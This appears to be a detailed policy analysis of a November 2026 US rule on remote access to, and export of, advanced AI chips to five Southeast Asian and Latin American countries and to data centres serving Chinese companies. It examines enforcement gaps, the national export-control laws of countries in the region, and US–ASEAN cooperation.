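By November 2026 the Commerce Department was being criticized over Megaspeed. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the new rule could help the department answer its critics. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. According to Stan, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen with a BIS rule. BIS officials still have to process the licence applications.

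Press accounts of the rule differ, perhaps partly because the press release discusses only remote access and omits the five-country licence. For example, the summary above *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) places the affected data centres in arms-embargoed countries. But the rule's text covers data centres "wherever located" if they serve companies from those countries, so a data centre in Johor or Paris can need a licence because of a tenant in Shanghai.

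The text also uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". An executive order required the change of name, but the chips are the same.

### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security says that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Sellers now need a licence to export or re-export advanced chips to any of these countries, or to transfer the chips within one. A Malaysian company therefore needs American permission to sell used H100 servers to a buyer in Malaysia. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

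The country licence does not apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States. Stan reports that the exempt companies must file monthly reports. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. Often this will be a server manufacturer rather than the American cloud company that uses them.

The rule may restrict server factories in Penang and elsewhere in the region less than it restricts data centres. It keeps a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which the Diffusion Rule created for companies that handle chips to develop or make products. The exception does not let these companies deliver the finished servers to a local data centre without a licence.

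The rule also affects chip designers in the five countries. Under existing US rules, factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show that it isn't. Designers in countries that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to help them show this. The change is meant to stop a Chinese company from having its own AI chips made through a design office in a country such as Singapore.

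### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

The data-centre control applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. Access can be direct or indirect, so a Chinese company that rents through a reseller counts. BIS will review applications case by case.

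The licence requirement applies to the hardware, not the rental contract. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position that cloud computing is not an export, without abandoning it. In practice the difference may be small, because the control also covers a later change of use. If a data centre in Johor buys chips for Malaysian customers and then rents more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance, US rules treat the rental as a new transfer even though the servers have not moved. The operator needs a licence for this transfer even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

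Sellers and data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) quotes a Thai industry source on the practical difficulty. A customer may rent a cluster in Thailand and pass the capacity on to someone else, so the operator has to find out who is behind the customer and who that customer's own customers are.

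| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian-owned company buys H100 servers for a data centre in Johor | No licence | Licence |
| It sells some of them to another Malaysian-owned company | No licence | Licence |
| Microsoft receives the same servers at its own Malaysian data centre | No licence | No licence, but the exporter must report |
| The Malaysian owner rents 500 H100s to a company in Shanghai | Generally no licence | No data-centre licence, unless linked sites bring the total above 12 million TPP |
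| It rents 1,000 H100s to the same company | Generally no licence | Licence |
| A French operator buys servers in order to rent 1,000 H100s to that company from Paris | Generally no licence | Licence |

An American cloud company in Johor is exempt only from the country licence, so it still needs a data-centre licence if it rents that much to Chinese customers. The control seems not to affect Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, since it covers hardware sent to overseas data centres.

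### How many chips make 12 million

Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives roughly 760 chips. These would fill 95 eight-chip servers, which together cost about $28 million and draw just under 1 megawatt before cooling.

The number of chips is less than half as large for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. Nvidia's data sheet for an eight-chip B200 server lists 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 9,000 trillion per chip. That figure again assumes sparsity, so only half of it, 4,500 trillion, counts. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 36,000, and dividing 12 million by 36,000 gives 333 chips. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's rack systems are even faster.

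| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips in 12 million TPP | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 eight-chip servers |
| GB200, in 72-chip racks | 40,000 | 300 | Just over four racks |
| GB300, in 72-chip racks | 60,000 | 200 | Just under three racks |

The GB300 figure is high because Nvidia built the chip to be especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, and the US definition uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. Most developers train at 8 or 16 bits, so the threshold allows a tenant less training power on GB300s than on H100s.

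A tenant can still train a large model with 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same computing power as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 760 chips. V3 is now two years old, and a company trying to match current American models would need far more computing power.

A Chinese company might try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten operators. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. This makes it hard to train one large model across the ten sites, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But ten separate clusters would still be useful for running finished models or testing smaller ones. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider submitting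 comments on both the threshold and the way the rule counts data centres together.

### The exception for recommender systems

The data-centre control does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose products or videos. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. This exclusion could matter a great deal in Thailand because TikTok, whose core business is recommending videos, accounts for most of the planned investment there.

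The exception is narrow. Sellers already needed a licence to supply restricted chips to TikTok's own data centres, because TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is headquartered in China. A Thai company that buys the chips to rent them to TikTok also needs the country licence.

The exception will be difficult to enforce. ByteDance develops both language models and recommender systems, and both can run on the same Nvidia chips, so an operator usually can't tell which a tenant is running. Enforcement would be easier if the tenant had to keep recommender systems on separate machines and let an auditor inspect the software.

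### The February deadline for existing rentals

Data centres already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

Indosat's Jakarta cluster for INF Tech has 2,304 GB200 chips. Without a licence, Indosat can let Chinese customers use only about 300 of them, or 13%. Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia has about 36,000 B200s, and the threshold would allow less than 1% of those.

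The threat may not worry an operator that already has all the chips it needs. It could keep its Chinese tenant for the rest of the chips' useful life and accept that it will get no more. However, most cloud companies have to buy new hardware every few years, and BIS can also put an operator on the Entity List, which would make it harder to buy spare parts and software.

The legal position of these older rentals is in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls some of the claims in the rule about them "significant but contestable". Operators had relied on BIS's earlier opinions, so any attempt to penalise them for past rentals could end up in court.

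BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but BIS may revise it after reading public comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, 29 days before the licence deadline.

The rule also fits poorly with the January 2026 policy under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers H200 sales to China case by case. A company in Shanghai could apply to install thousands of H200s at home, while an operator in Johor that rents chips to it now needs a licence for 760. For the B200, policy is stricter on sales to China than on rentals abroad, because BIS presumes denial of the sales but will consider the rentals on their merits. A defender of the policy could say that both arrangements give officials the user's name in advance.

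### Nvidia stops shipments

Dell and Super Micro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to a *Financial Times* report of 26 November carried by The Straits Times as *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. Brazil faces the same licence requirement but was not among the countries named.

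The law explains much of this halt. After 19 November a manufacturer could not ship to a Thai-owned data centre without a licence, although some consignments already on the way had 30 days' grace under certain conditions. A complete halt goes further than the rule because it would also stop deliveries to Microsoft or Google. Nvidia may have wanted time to set up the reports that the exemption requires, or it may not have trusted its partners to tell exempt buyers from others, either of which would be understandable after Megaspeed.

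In early December Nvidia extended the halt, telling server suppliers and manufacturing partners to stop shipments immediately while it adapted to the rules, according to Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026). The "global" freeze in the title can hardly include servers for American data centres, which are Nvidia's largest market. If the freeze extends to countries outside the five, Nvidia is being stricter than the government, perhaps because the data-centre control applies everywhere and it must first find out whom its customers serve.

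### Projects in Thailand and Malaysia

Operators in Thailand may delay or revise projects while they work out which licences they need, particularly if they depend on Chinese tenants, the industry source told The Nation Thailand. The source also expected higher costs for checking customers and lower revenue if operators had to leave capacity empty. Ordinary server hosting and corporate cloud services that do not use advanced AI chips should continue normally.

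These are one unnamed person's predictions from the day the rule took effect. The ownership of Thailand's data centres gives a rough idea of how many projects the rule might affect. Of the 42 projects that the Board of Investment counted in August, 5 had American parents and would be exempt from the country licence. Another 10 had Chinese parents and already needed a licence. If the operators buy their own AI chips, the new requirement applies to the other 27, of which 15 are Thai.

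Delay is expensive even for a developer that has not paid for its servers. At the Board of Investment's average of $7 million a megawatt, a 10 MW building costs $70 million. A developer that borrowed it all at 8% would pay nearly half a million dollars a month in interest while it waited. In Johor, it might also use less of its reserved power than the state requires.

Governments in the region have responded cautiously. Thailand was reviewing the rule on 18 November and cited a "chip import share" of 0.7%, according to a headline in The Nation Thailand. If that figure counts only chips arriving from the United States, it is a poor measure of the country's exposure, because most Nvidia servers come from Taiwan or elsewhere in Asia. Malaysia asked Washington for clarification and for the names of companies importing the chips. Singapore contacted its businesses about the new requirements.

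They have reason to be careful, because the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower status in the US export control system. China, which has more leverage, was blunter. Its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

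### What a licence would have caught

The main argument for the rule is that it lets BIS check sales before they happen. Until November, a manufacturer could ship thousands of servers to an unknown company in Bangkok, and BIS might learn of it only from its own investigators. A licence application gives BIS the buyer's name, the quantity and the address before the servers leave the factory. The rule puts the burden on manufacturers such as Dell, which will usually comply because they have a lot to lose by ignoring a licence requirement.

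In the Super Micro case, a licence officer could have asked where one customer would put thousands of servers. That question might have been enough to stop the early orders, but the alleged false leases could also have persuaded BIS to approve them, as could the buyer's government ties if the buyer was OBON. BIS would have had more leverage over later orders, because it could have refused further licences until the customer showed that the first servers were running.

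The rule would have done less to prevent the resale of servers after delivery. If Aperia's alleged sales of 917 servers to Shi Bingzhe's companies took place within Singapore, each sale that included restricted servers would now need a US licence. A seller that had already lied to the manufacturer would be unlikely to apply for one, and nobody at the warehouse would check, though American prosecutors could bring an extra charge.

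The November 2026 rule would have made almost no difference to the two mislabelled shipments that Malaysian customs seized at Kuala Lumpur airport. If the servers were restricted and bound for China, the re-export already required a US licence.

The data-centre control seems more likely to change behaviour, because the rentals were open, lawful and very large. Indosat and Aolani have signed contracts, and their suppliers and tenants know who they are. Operators like these will probably apply for licences or cut their Chinese business. Whether that slows Chinese AI development depends on how many licences BIS grants and how quickly tenants can move to Chinese chips.

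### The advantage to American cloud companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring restricted chips into Thailand without a country licence, while a Thai competitor has to apply for one and wait. The Nation Thailand's source expects some corporate customers to move to the American companies for this reason. That expectation is reasonable, but Nvidia's halt may have delayed the benefit to the American companies if it stopped their deliveries too.

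A defence of the exemption is that the parent company is subject to US law. US authorities can subpoena Microsoft's records and prosecute its managers without asking another government for help. By contrast, investigators are still trying to establish who owns Megaspeed.

But an American address is weak evidence of good conduct. Prosecutors allege that the group in the Florida case bought its chips through a company in Tampa. A similar front company could open an office in Kuala Lumpur and pose as an American company expanding abroad. The exporter would report the company's name and the number of chips to BIS, but this would help only if somebody then checked whether the company had a data centre. Exempting only companies that have passed an inspection, whatever their nationality, would be fairer to Thai operators and harder to abuse.

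### Smugglers turn to Europe

On 8 December, less than three weeks after the rule took effect, Morales (2026) reported in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* that the licence requirement had disrupted the smuggling route through the region. Morales also described a shortage of AI chips in China that threatened to slow development there.

If this is right, it supports both sides. The rule and the halt have made chips harder to get, as intended, but smugglers have started looking for another route. Sellers still need no country licence to supply most locally owned European companies, and the extra distance does little to prevent smuggling because air freight costs little compared with a server.

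It is too early to say how much smuggling has moved to Europe. Smugglers can ask European dealers for quotes within days, but buying, delivering and re-exporting large numbers of servers usually takes longer. Any servers that have already reached China from Europe may belong to deals that began before November. A better test will be whether orders from new and little-known European buyers rise over the next few months. Nvidia and the server manufacturers can see those orders before anyone else.

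The rule may still be useful even if smuggling moves elsewhere. Smugglers had years to build contacts, warehouses and front companies in Southeast Asia, and starting again would take time and money. The data-centre control also applies to Chinese tenants in Europe. For hardware, Washington's obvious next step would be to add European countries to the list of five. If it added Germany or the Netherlands, it would impose a licence requirement on close allies that even the AI Diffusion Rule largely exempted.

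## Export-control laws and cooperation across the region

Most Southeast Asian governments have laws that let them stop a shipment of centrifuge parts, but only Malaysia has a rule written for AI chips. A trader elsewhere in the region can therefore break American law by re-exporting a restricted server without necessarily committing a local offence. The United States has tried to narrow this gap with inspections and trade agreements, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has only one export control officer post in Southeast Asia. The most ambitious US agreement, signed with Malaysia in October 2025, was apparently still not in force in early December 2026.

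### Six national laws

In the table below, transit includes transshipment. Brokering means arranging a sale between two other countries, often without touching the goods.

| Country | Main law | Exports, transit and brokering | AI chips | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act | All three, with narrower controls on transit and brokering | No rule using the American thresholds | Singapore Customs |
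| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | All three, but brokering only for listed goods | Covered since July 2025 by a special directive | Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry |
| Philippines | Strategic Trade Management Act 2015 | All three | No dedicated rule | Strategic Trade Management Office |
| Thailand | Trade Controls of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act 2019 | The act covers all three, but permits so far apply only to exports and re-exports of some nuclear-related goods | No permit requirement yet | Department of Foreign Trade |
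| Vietnam | Decree 259 of 2025 | Exports and transit; brokering is not among the activities that need a licence | No dedicated rule, though the control list includes electronics | Ministry of Industry and Trade |
| Indonesia | No general law | Separate rules for arms, nuclear material and some chemicals | No | Several ministries and customs |

Vietnam has the newest law, *Decree 259/2025/ND-CP on strategic trade control* (2025), which took effect on 10 October 2025, the day it was issued. It set up a catalogue of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in ten main categories ranging from radioactive materials to drones (Baker McKenzie, *Vietnam new decree on strategic trade control*, 2025). Several ministries issue the licences, led by the trade ministry (LuatVietnam, *Two types of licenses for export and transshipment of dual-use goods*).

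Besides weapons of mass destruction, the decree also covers conventional weapons and the dual-use items that help to develop, produce or deploy them, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Government issues decree on strategic trade control*. It could therefore cover a server used to design an ordinary fighter aircraft. In most of the region, before restricting the server, officials would have to connect it with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or with a missile to carry one.

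Indonesia is at the other extreme. Indosat rents Blackwell racks in Jakarta to a Chinese company. If an exporter shipped those racks to Shanghai and declared them accurately to customs, it would break American export controls but probably no Indonesian ones.

### How a shipment breaks US law but no local law

Most of these laws go back to UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The Council adopted it in 2004, shortly after investigators exposed the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had obtained centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. The resolution requires every UN member to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups, including by controlling the export, transit, transshipment and brokering of related goods.

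The resolution does not specify which goods to control, so countries mostly borrow lists negotiated in four multilateral groups. The most relevant to computers is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. No Southeast Asian country belongs to any of the four groups, but Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand have modelled their lists on the European Union's, which combines the groups' lists.

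The United States wrote its AI chip controls by itself. It would have had trouble getting them through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus and includes Russia. New American concerns usually reach customs offices in Bangkok or Manila through Wassenaar. That route does not work for AI chips, so each government has to decide separately whether to copy the American controls.

If a Thai company bought 50 H100 servers in 2025, honestly intending to use them itself, and sold them a year later to a buyer in Shenzhen without an American licence, US prosecutors could charge its managers. Thai prosecutors might have nothing to charge them with if the company declared the shipment to Thai customs as AI servers, because the declaration would be accurate and Thailand requires no permit for such servers.

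If the company had labelled the servers as spare parts, it would also have broken Thai customs law. The legal risk in Thailand comes mostly from lying about the shipment, although the United States objects to the shipment itself.

The older lists may cover some AI servers by accident, because they control computers that are very fast at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations. The Wassenaar threshold is 70 "weighted teraflops", or trillions of 64-bit operations a second multiplied by a factor that depends on the type of processor. An eight-chip H100 server performs about 270 trillion of these operations a second. Multiplied by the usual factor of 0.3, that is about 80 weighted teraflops, just over the threshold.

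Nvidia cut most of the 64-bit speed from its newer B300 to favour the shorter numbers that AI models use. An eight-chip B300 server performs about 10 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 3 on the older measure. By the American measure, total processing performance, each of its chips is more than three times as powerful as an H100. A country that relied only on the older threshold could require a permit for a 2022 server but not for its much more capable successor.

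This is a rough calculation, not an official classification. Malaysia's trade ministry treats the chips as unlisted goods, and Singapore's police have brought no charges under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act in their case over Nvidia servers. Still, it would be worth asking both governments whether they have ever required a permit for an H100 server under the old entry.

### Thailand's legal powers

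Thailand's 2019 act covers re-exports, transit, transshipment and brokering as well as exports, and lets the Ministry of Commerce set the detailed rules, according to Baker McKenzie's *New Trade Control on Weapons of Mass Destruction Related Items Act*. The main provisions took effect in January 2020, but nearly two years later the act still lacked the regulations needed to apply it, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Regulation on DUI Control Measure* (2021) pointed out.

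The first important regulation created a "catch-all control", which authorises the Department of Foreign Trade to inspect, investigate and suspend shipments of dual-use goods, including those only passing through Thailand (Rödl & Partner, *Export Controls for Dual-Use Items*, 2022). This is Thailand's strongest power over suspicious cargo. But the act exists to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, so officials need some reason to think that a shipment of servers is connected to such weapons.

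In 2026 the ministry began adding ordinary permits. A notice dated 30 April set out the control list, which has two categories, one of them for dual-use goods, according to Thairath Online. The department had earlier used the European classification to count 1,775 dual-use items in ten categories, numbered 0 to 9 (Mondaq, *Thailand to implement new export licensing rules for dual use items*).

So far, the permit requirement applies only to part of category 0, which covers nuclear materials, facilities and equipment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Thailand imposes export and re-export permit requirements* (2026). Electronics are in category 3 and computers in category 4. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, advises companies to prepare for further phases. Even if a later phase includes computers, it will cover only those that meet the technical description on the list, and the B300 calculation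 suggests that the newest AI servers might not.

Transit is also a weak point because nobody currently has to apply for permission beforehand, although the department can suspend a suspicious transit shipment under the catch-all power. The ministry plans to study whether it can regulate transit and transshipment without burdening business, according to Nation Thailand's *Commerce ministry launches ‘licensing’ scheme to control dual-use exports*.

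Because of these limits, the Bangkok company in the Super Micro case might have broken no Thai export law, even if everything American prosecutors allege is true. In the December 2026 indictment, prosecutors now also allege that one defendant's company develops components for Chinese missiles. Resolution 1540 covers missiles that can carry nuclear weapons, so Thai investigators could ask whether anyone in Bangkok knew of a connection to such missiles. But the allegation is about a broker's company, and prosecutors have published little about what the servers were used for.

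Thailand could solve much of the problem by copying Malaysia, which used an existing power over unlisted goods to issue a directive on AI chips. The Thai act may not give the ministry as convenient a power, and Malaysia's directive has legal weaknesses. But a Thai permit requirement for computers above a stated performance level would be simpler to enforce than a rule that depends on proving a link to weapons.

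### BIS officers and end-use checks

BIS has eleven posts abroad for export control officers, according to its *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page. These officers are special agents attached to American embassies and consulates, and much of their work is end-use checks.

One of the eleven export control officers that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posts abroad works in Singapore. BIS's web page lists the Singapore office as the source of information on trade controls in Australia, Singapore and Malaysia. The page does not assign Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam or the Philippines to any office, but the officers have regional duties, and the one in Singapore probably covers at least some of these countries. Four other officers work along likely smuggling routes, one in Hong Kong, one in Taipei and two in Beijing.

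An officer can visit a customer before BIS decides on a licence application (a pre-licence check) or after the goods arrive. Visits after delivery can also cover goods that needed no licence, such as the Bangkok company's supposed servers in December 2025.

In the financial year to September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before a licence decision. Officers posted abroad made about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,620. If all eleven posts were filled all year, that is an average of 147 checks per post, or about three a week.

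This is a respectable pace for one person, but Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects. At the average rate, the Singapore officer would need more than nine months to visit each of them once, with no time left for Thailand or for goods other than chips. Each visit would also take far longer than usual, because the officer would have to compare thousands of serial numbers with the invoices.

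BIS has known for years that it has too few officers overseas. Matthew Axelrod, then its top enforcement official, said in September 2024 that it had about 11 and wanted more (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says*, 2024). To compensate, BIS sometimes sent agents on trips from the United States to carry out checks. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2025 would require at least 20 officers (Export Compliance Daily, *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS*, 2025). BIS has asked for 40 more in its fiscal 2027 budget request (Mondaq, *BIS budget request FY2027*).

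Forty more officers would bring the total to 51. If Singapore kept its present share, it would have four or five officers, enough to post one permanently in Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur. The November 2026 licence rule makes extra officers more useful than they would have been a year earlier, because officers can now visit many more buyers in the region before BIS decides whether to allow a sale.

Any additional officers would still need the host government, or at least the company, to let them in. They would also need cooperation from more than one country in cases like Megaspeed's, where the June 2025 visit took place in Singapore but the servers had gone to Malaysia.

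### The trade texts of October 2025

On 26 October 2025, during President Trump's visit to Kuala Lumpur, the United States signed a trade agreement with Malaysia and issued a joint statement with Thailand. Both documents mention export controls, but only the Malaysian agreement creates detailed obligations.

Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) requires Malaysia, "through its domestic regulatory process", to cooperate in controlling sensitive technology and "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" the controls, for example by selling China what American companies may not.

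The clause on the Entity List, the American blacklist, is softer. Malaysia shall cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with companies on the list, as far as its own law allows. In return, the United States "may" take that cooperation into account when it applies its export controls, but it is not obliged to.

The alignment clause is hard to reconcile with Malaysia's stated policy of not enforcing other countries' unilateral controls. A Malaysian official could argue that the phrase "through its domestic regulatory process" lets the country decide how closely to align, and perhaps when. It is also unclear whether "in force" means the controls that existed when the two leaders signed or whatever Washington adopts later. On the second reading, Malaysia would also have to match the November 2026 rule, including its limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

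The agreement also contains a promise to combat transshipment, meaning the routing of goods through Malaysia to avoid American import duties, such as Chinese products relabelled as Malaysian. The promise does not cover AI chips on their way to China.

The whole agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures. Malaysia had not ratified it by June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In July the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would assess the agreement and consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). Malaysia has not announced ratification since, so Article 5.2 was probably not yet binding in early December.

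Even so, it gives Washington leverage. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed extra tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods, and is considering up to 25% if it finds Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). Malaysia wants to hold Washington to the agreement's overall level of 19% and has until the first quarter of 2027 to make its case. It would be awkward for Malaysia to insist on the promised tariff while rejecting the same agreement's export-control clause.

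The Thai text is a framework for a later agreement and contains only a general commitment to cooperate on export controls. It is a political statement, so it gives Thai customs officers no new powers and requires nobody to apply for a permit. Thailand could sign a binding agreement like Malaysia's, but it would still have to extend its own permit rules to AI chips before its officials could make much use of the agreement.

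In its annual report to Congress, BIS says that reciprocal trade agreements with several countries "require foreign parties to align with U.S. controls" and to coordinate enforcement. This fairly describes the agreement Malaysia signed, but BIS leaves out that Malaysia had not ratified it.

### Sharing information with Washington

The US government complains that too many chips pass through the region, whose governments complain that they get too little information from Washington. Singapore spent more than a year asking American authorities for evidence about Megaspeed and received little. Malaysia has asked for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips because it keeps no such list. With the names, it could track the shipments in a public registry, according to The News International.

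These requests seem reasonable, particularly from governments that Washington criticises for weak enforcement. But the US has some reasons to be cautious. US law generally keeps the information in export licence applications confidential, although the Commerce Secretary can release it in the national interest. Prosecutors also tend to protect evidence before a trial, and a leaked list of suspects could alert the people on it.

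None of this justifies withholding everything. American officials could share servers' serial numbers without naming suspects or revealing how an investigation began. Malaysian customs could then check those numbers against machines leaving Kuala Lumpur airport, and a match would give both governments information that neither could get alone.

Malaysia has already done more than its formal position requires. On 18 November Johari said data centres should comply with the new American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia then told operators to avoid Megaspeed and the other newly blacklisted companies, which is close to what the unratified agreement would require. This seems a workable compromise for now, because officials can warn companies about American penalties without writing American rules into Malaysian law.

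### ASEAN and cooperation between neighbours

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's main intergovernmental group, has no common list of controlled strategic goods. Its members have not announced a shared database of export licences or a joint prosecution over AI chips. If Malaysia refuses a company a permit, the company could apply in another country, where officials might not know about the refusal.

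ASEAN's customs cooperation mostly speeds up trade. Through the ASEAN Single Window, members exchange certificates of origin and other customs documents electronically. A separate transit system lets a truck cross several countries, including Malaysia, Thailand and Laos, under a single customs declaration. These systems save legitimate exporters time and money, but they would also help a smuggler with convincing papers, who could use the transit system to move goods close to the Chinese border.

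The same systems could help with enforcement if governments put better information into them. ASEAN already has common eight-digit customs codes, which are more detailed than the six-digit codes used worldwide. Members could create a code for servers above a certain performance, which would make Malaysia's exports of AI servers to Thailand visible in both countries' statistics. This modest technical change would not require anyone to endorse American policy. It would not catch traders who deliberately choose the wrong code, but it would make their totals easier to question.

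Criminal investigators can use the mutual legal assistance treaty that ASEAN members signed in 2004 to obtain documents and witness statements from another member country. A government can refuse a request if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law, so a request based only on violations of American export controls would be weak. Because fraud is a crime everywhere in the region, Singapore's decision to prosecute false statements to suppliers should also make it easier to ask Malaysia for records of where the servers went.

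Singapore and Malaysia also cooperate directly. In November 2026 Malaysia said it was working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). But neither Singapore nor Malaysia has publicly accounted for the servers in Singapore's fraud case, and they are still investigating separately.

The United States, the European Union and Japan have long run programmes to help Southeast Asian officials draft control lists and recognise sensitive goods, and the World Customs Organization also trains customs officers. Much of this training grew out of UN Security Council Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, so it typically covers chemicals or centrifuge parts. Restricted servers are harder to recognise because they look much like other servers. To tell them apart, an officer needs the model number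 and a table of chip performance.

Countries in the region also make arrangements with partners outside ASEAN. According to Vietnam's chamber of commerce (VCCI, 2026), Vietnam signed a memorandum on export-control cooperation with South Korea in April 2026, and the South Korean delegation praised Vietnam for acting so soon after its decree. South Korea has long controlled electronics exports and belongs to all four multilateral export-control groups, so it can offer Vietnam practical help without the political drawbacks of an agreement with Washington.

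### Why governments are cautious

China is the largest trading partner of most countries in the region, and many of the data centres there depend on Chinese customers. Singapore has a practical reason to worry about having to enforce Beijing's restrictions as well as Washington's, because China controls exports of rare earths and other materials that American companies need. Chinese officials told Malaysia in November 2025 that parts of its agreement with the United States concerned them.

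The other common objection concerns sovereignty. Malaysia's trade ministry defended the agreement that month as a response to American tariffs and said it fully protected the country's freedom to make policy, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025). That claim is hard to reconcile with a promise to align with "all" of another country's unilateral controls. The ministry's best answer is probably that Malaysia can still decline to ratify the agreement and, if it does ratify, can leave on 180 days' notice.

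Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim tried to clarify Malaysia's position on 1 December 2026. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). This does not quite address the dispute, because the November rule covers who receives restricted chips and who uses them over a network, and most Nvidia servers in Malaysia contain chips made in Taiwan. His statement leaves open what Malaysia would do about a locally owned data centre that rents American chips to a Chinese company.

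However, staying out of the dispute is becoming more costly. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Teoh reports that bankers had put about half of the financing deals for upcoming projects on hold by mid-November, before the American rule took effect. On 6 December Anwar called the restrictions quite worrying but said the situation was under control for now (Malaysiakini, *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*, 2026).

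American officials can reply that neutrality has in practice helped China. Chips left the region for China partly because local law gave nobody a reason to stop them, and the companies involved could keep buying more. But the country licence of November 2026 applies to both Malaysia, which requires a permit for AI chips, and Indonesia, which has no general export-control law, so other governments have little incentive to follow Malaysia's example.

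### What closer cooperation could bring

For the United States, the main benefit of local enforcement would be access to records and hardware. A Malaysian official can ask a landlord for entry logs, compare them with customs records and seize a server at the airport, none of which an American officer can do alone. Local enforcement would also reach companies that are not deterred by the Entity List because they never expected to buy American goods openly.

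Quicker and more predictable licences would be the most valuable thing the region could get in return for cooperation. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, and it now has to consider sales to five more countries. It could offer faster decisions to data centres that register their servers and accept regular inspections by their own government. Local officials would do most of the inspections, which would also ease the shortage of American officers.

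Such an offer should depend on things both sides can measure, such as how many servers inspectors have matched to serial numbers. If a country met the standard for a year or two, Washington could drop its licence requirement for registered sites there. Vietnam has a similar interest, since it has long asked the United States to remove it from Country Group D:1 and can now cite its own control law in support.

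Thailand or Malaysia could prohibit anyone from exporting a high-performance server under false papers or without telling the authorities where it is going, whatever its brand or destination. This would not require either government to enforce every American control, and Beijing would find it harder to object to a rule that also covered Chinese chips. Washington would get a record of where the servers went, though less than the full alignment it wrote into the Malaysian agreement.

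## How much hardware reaches China and how it could be traced

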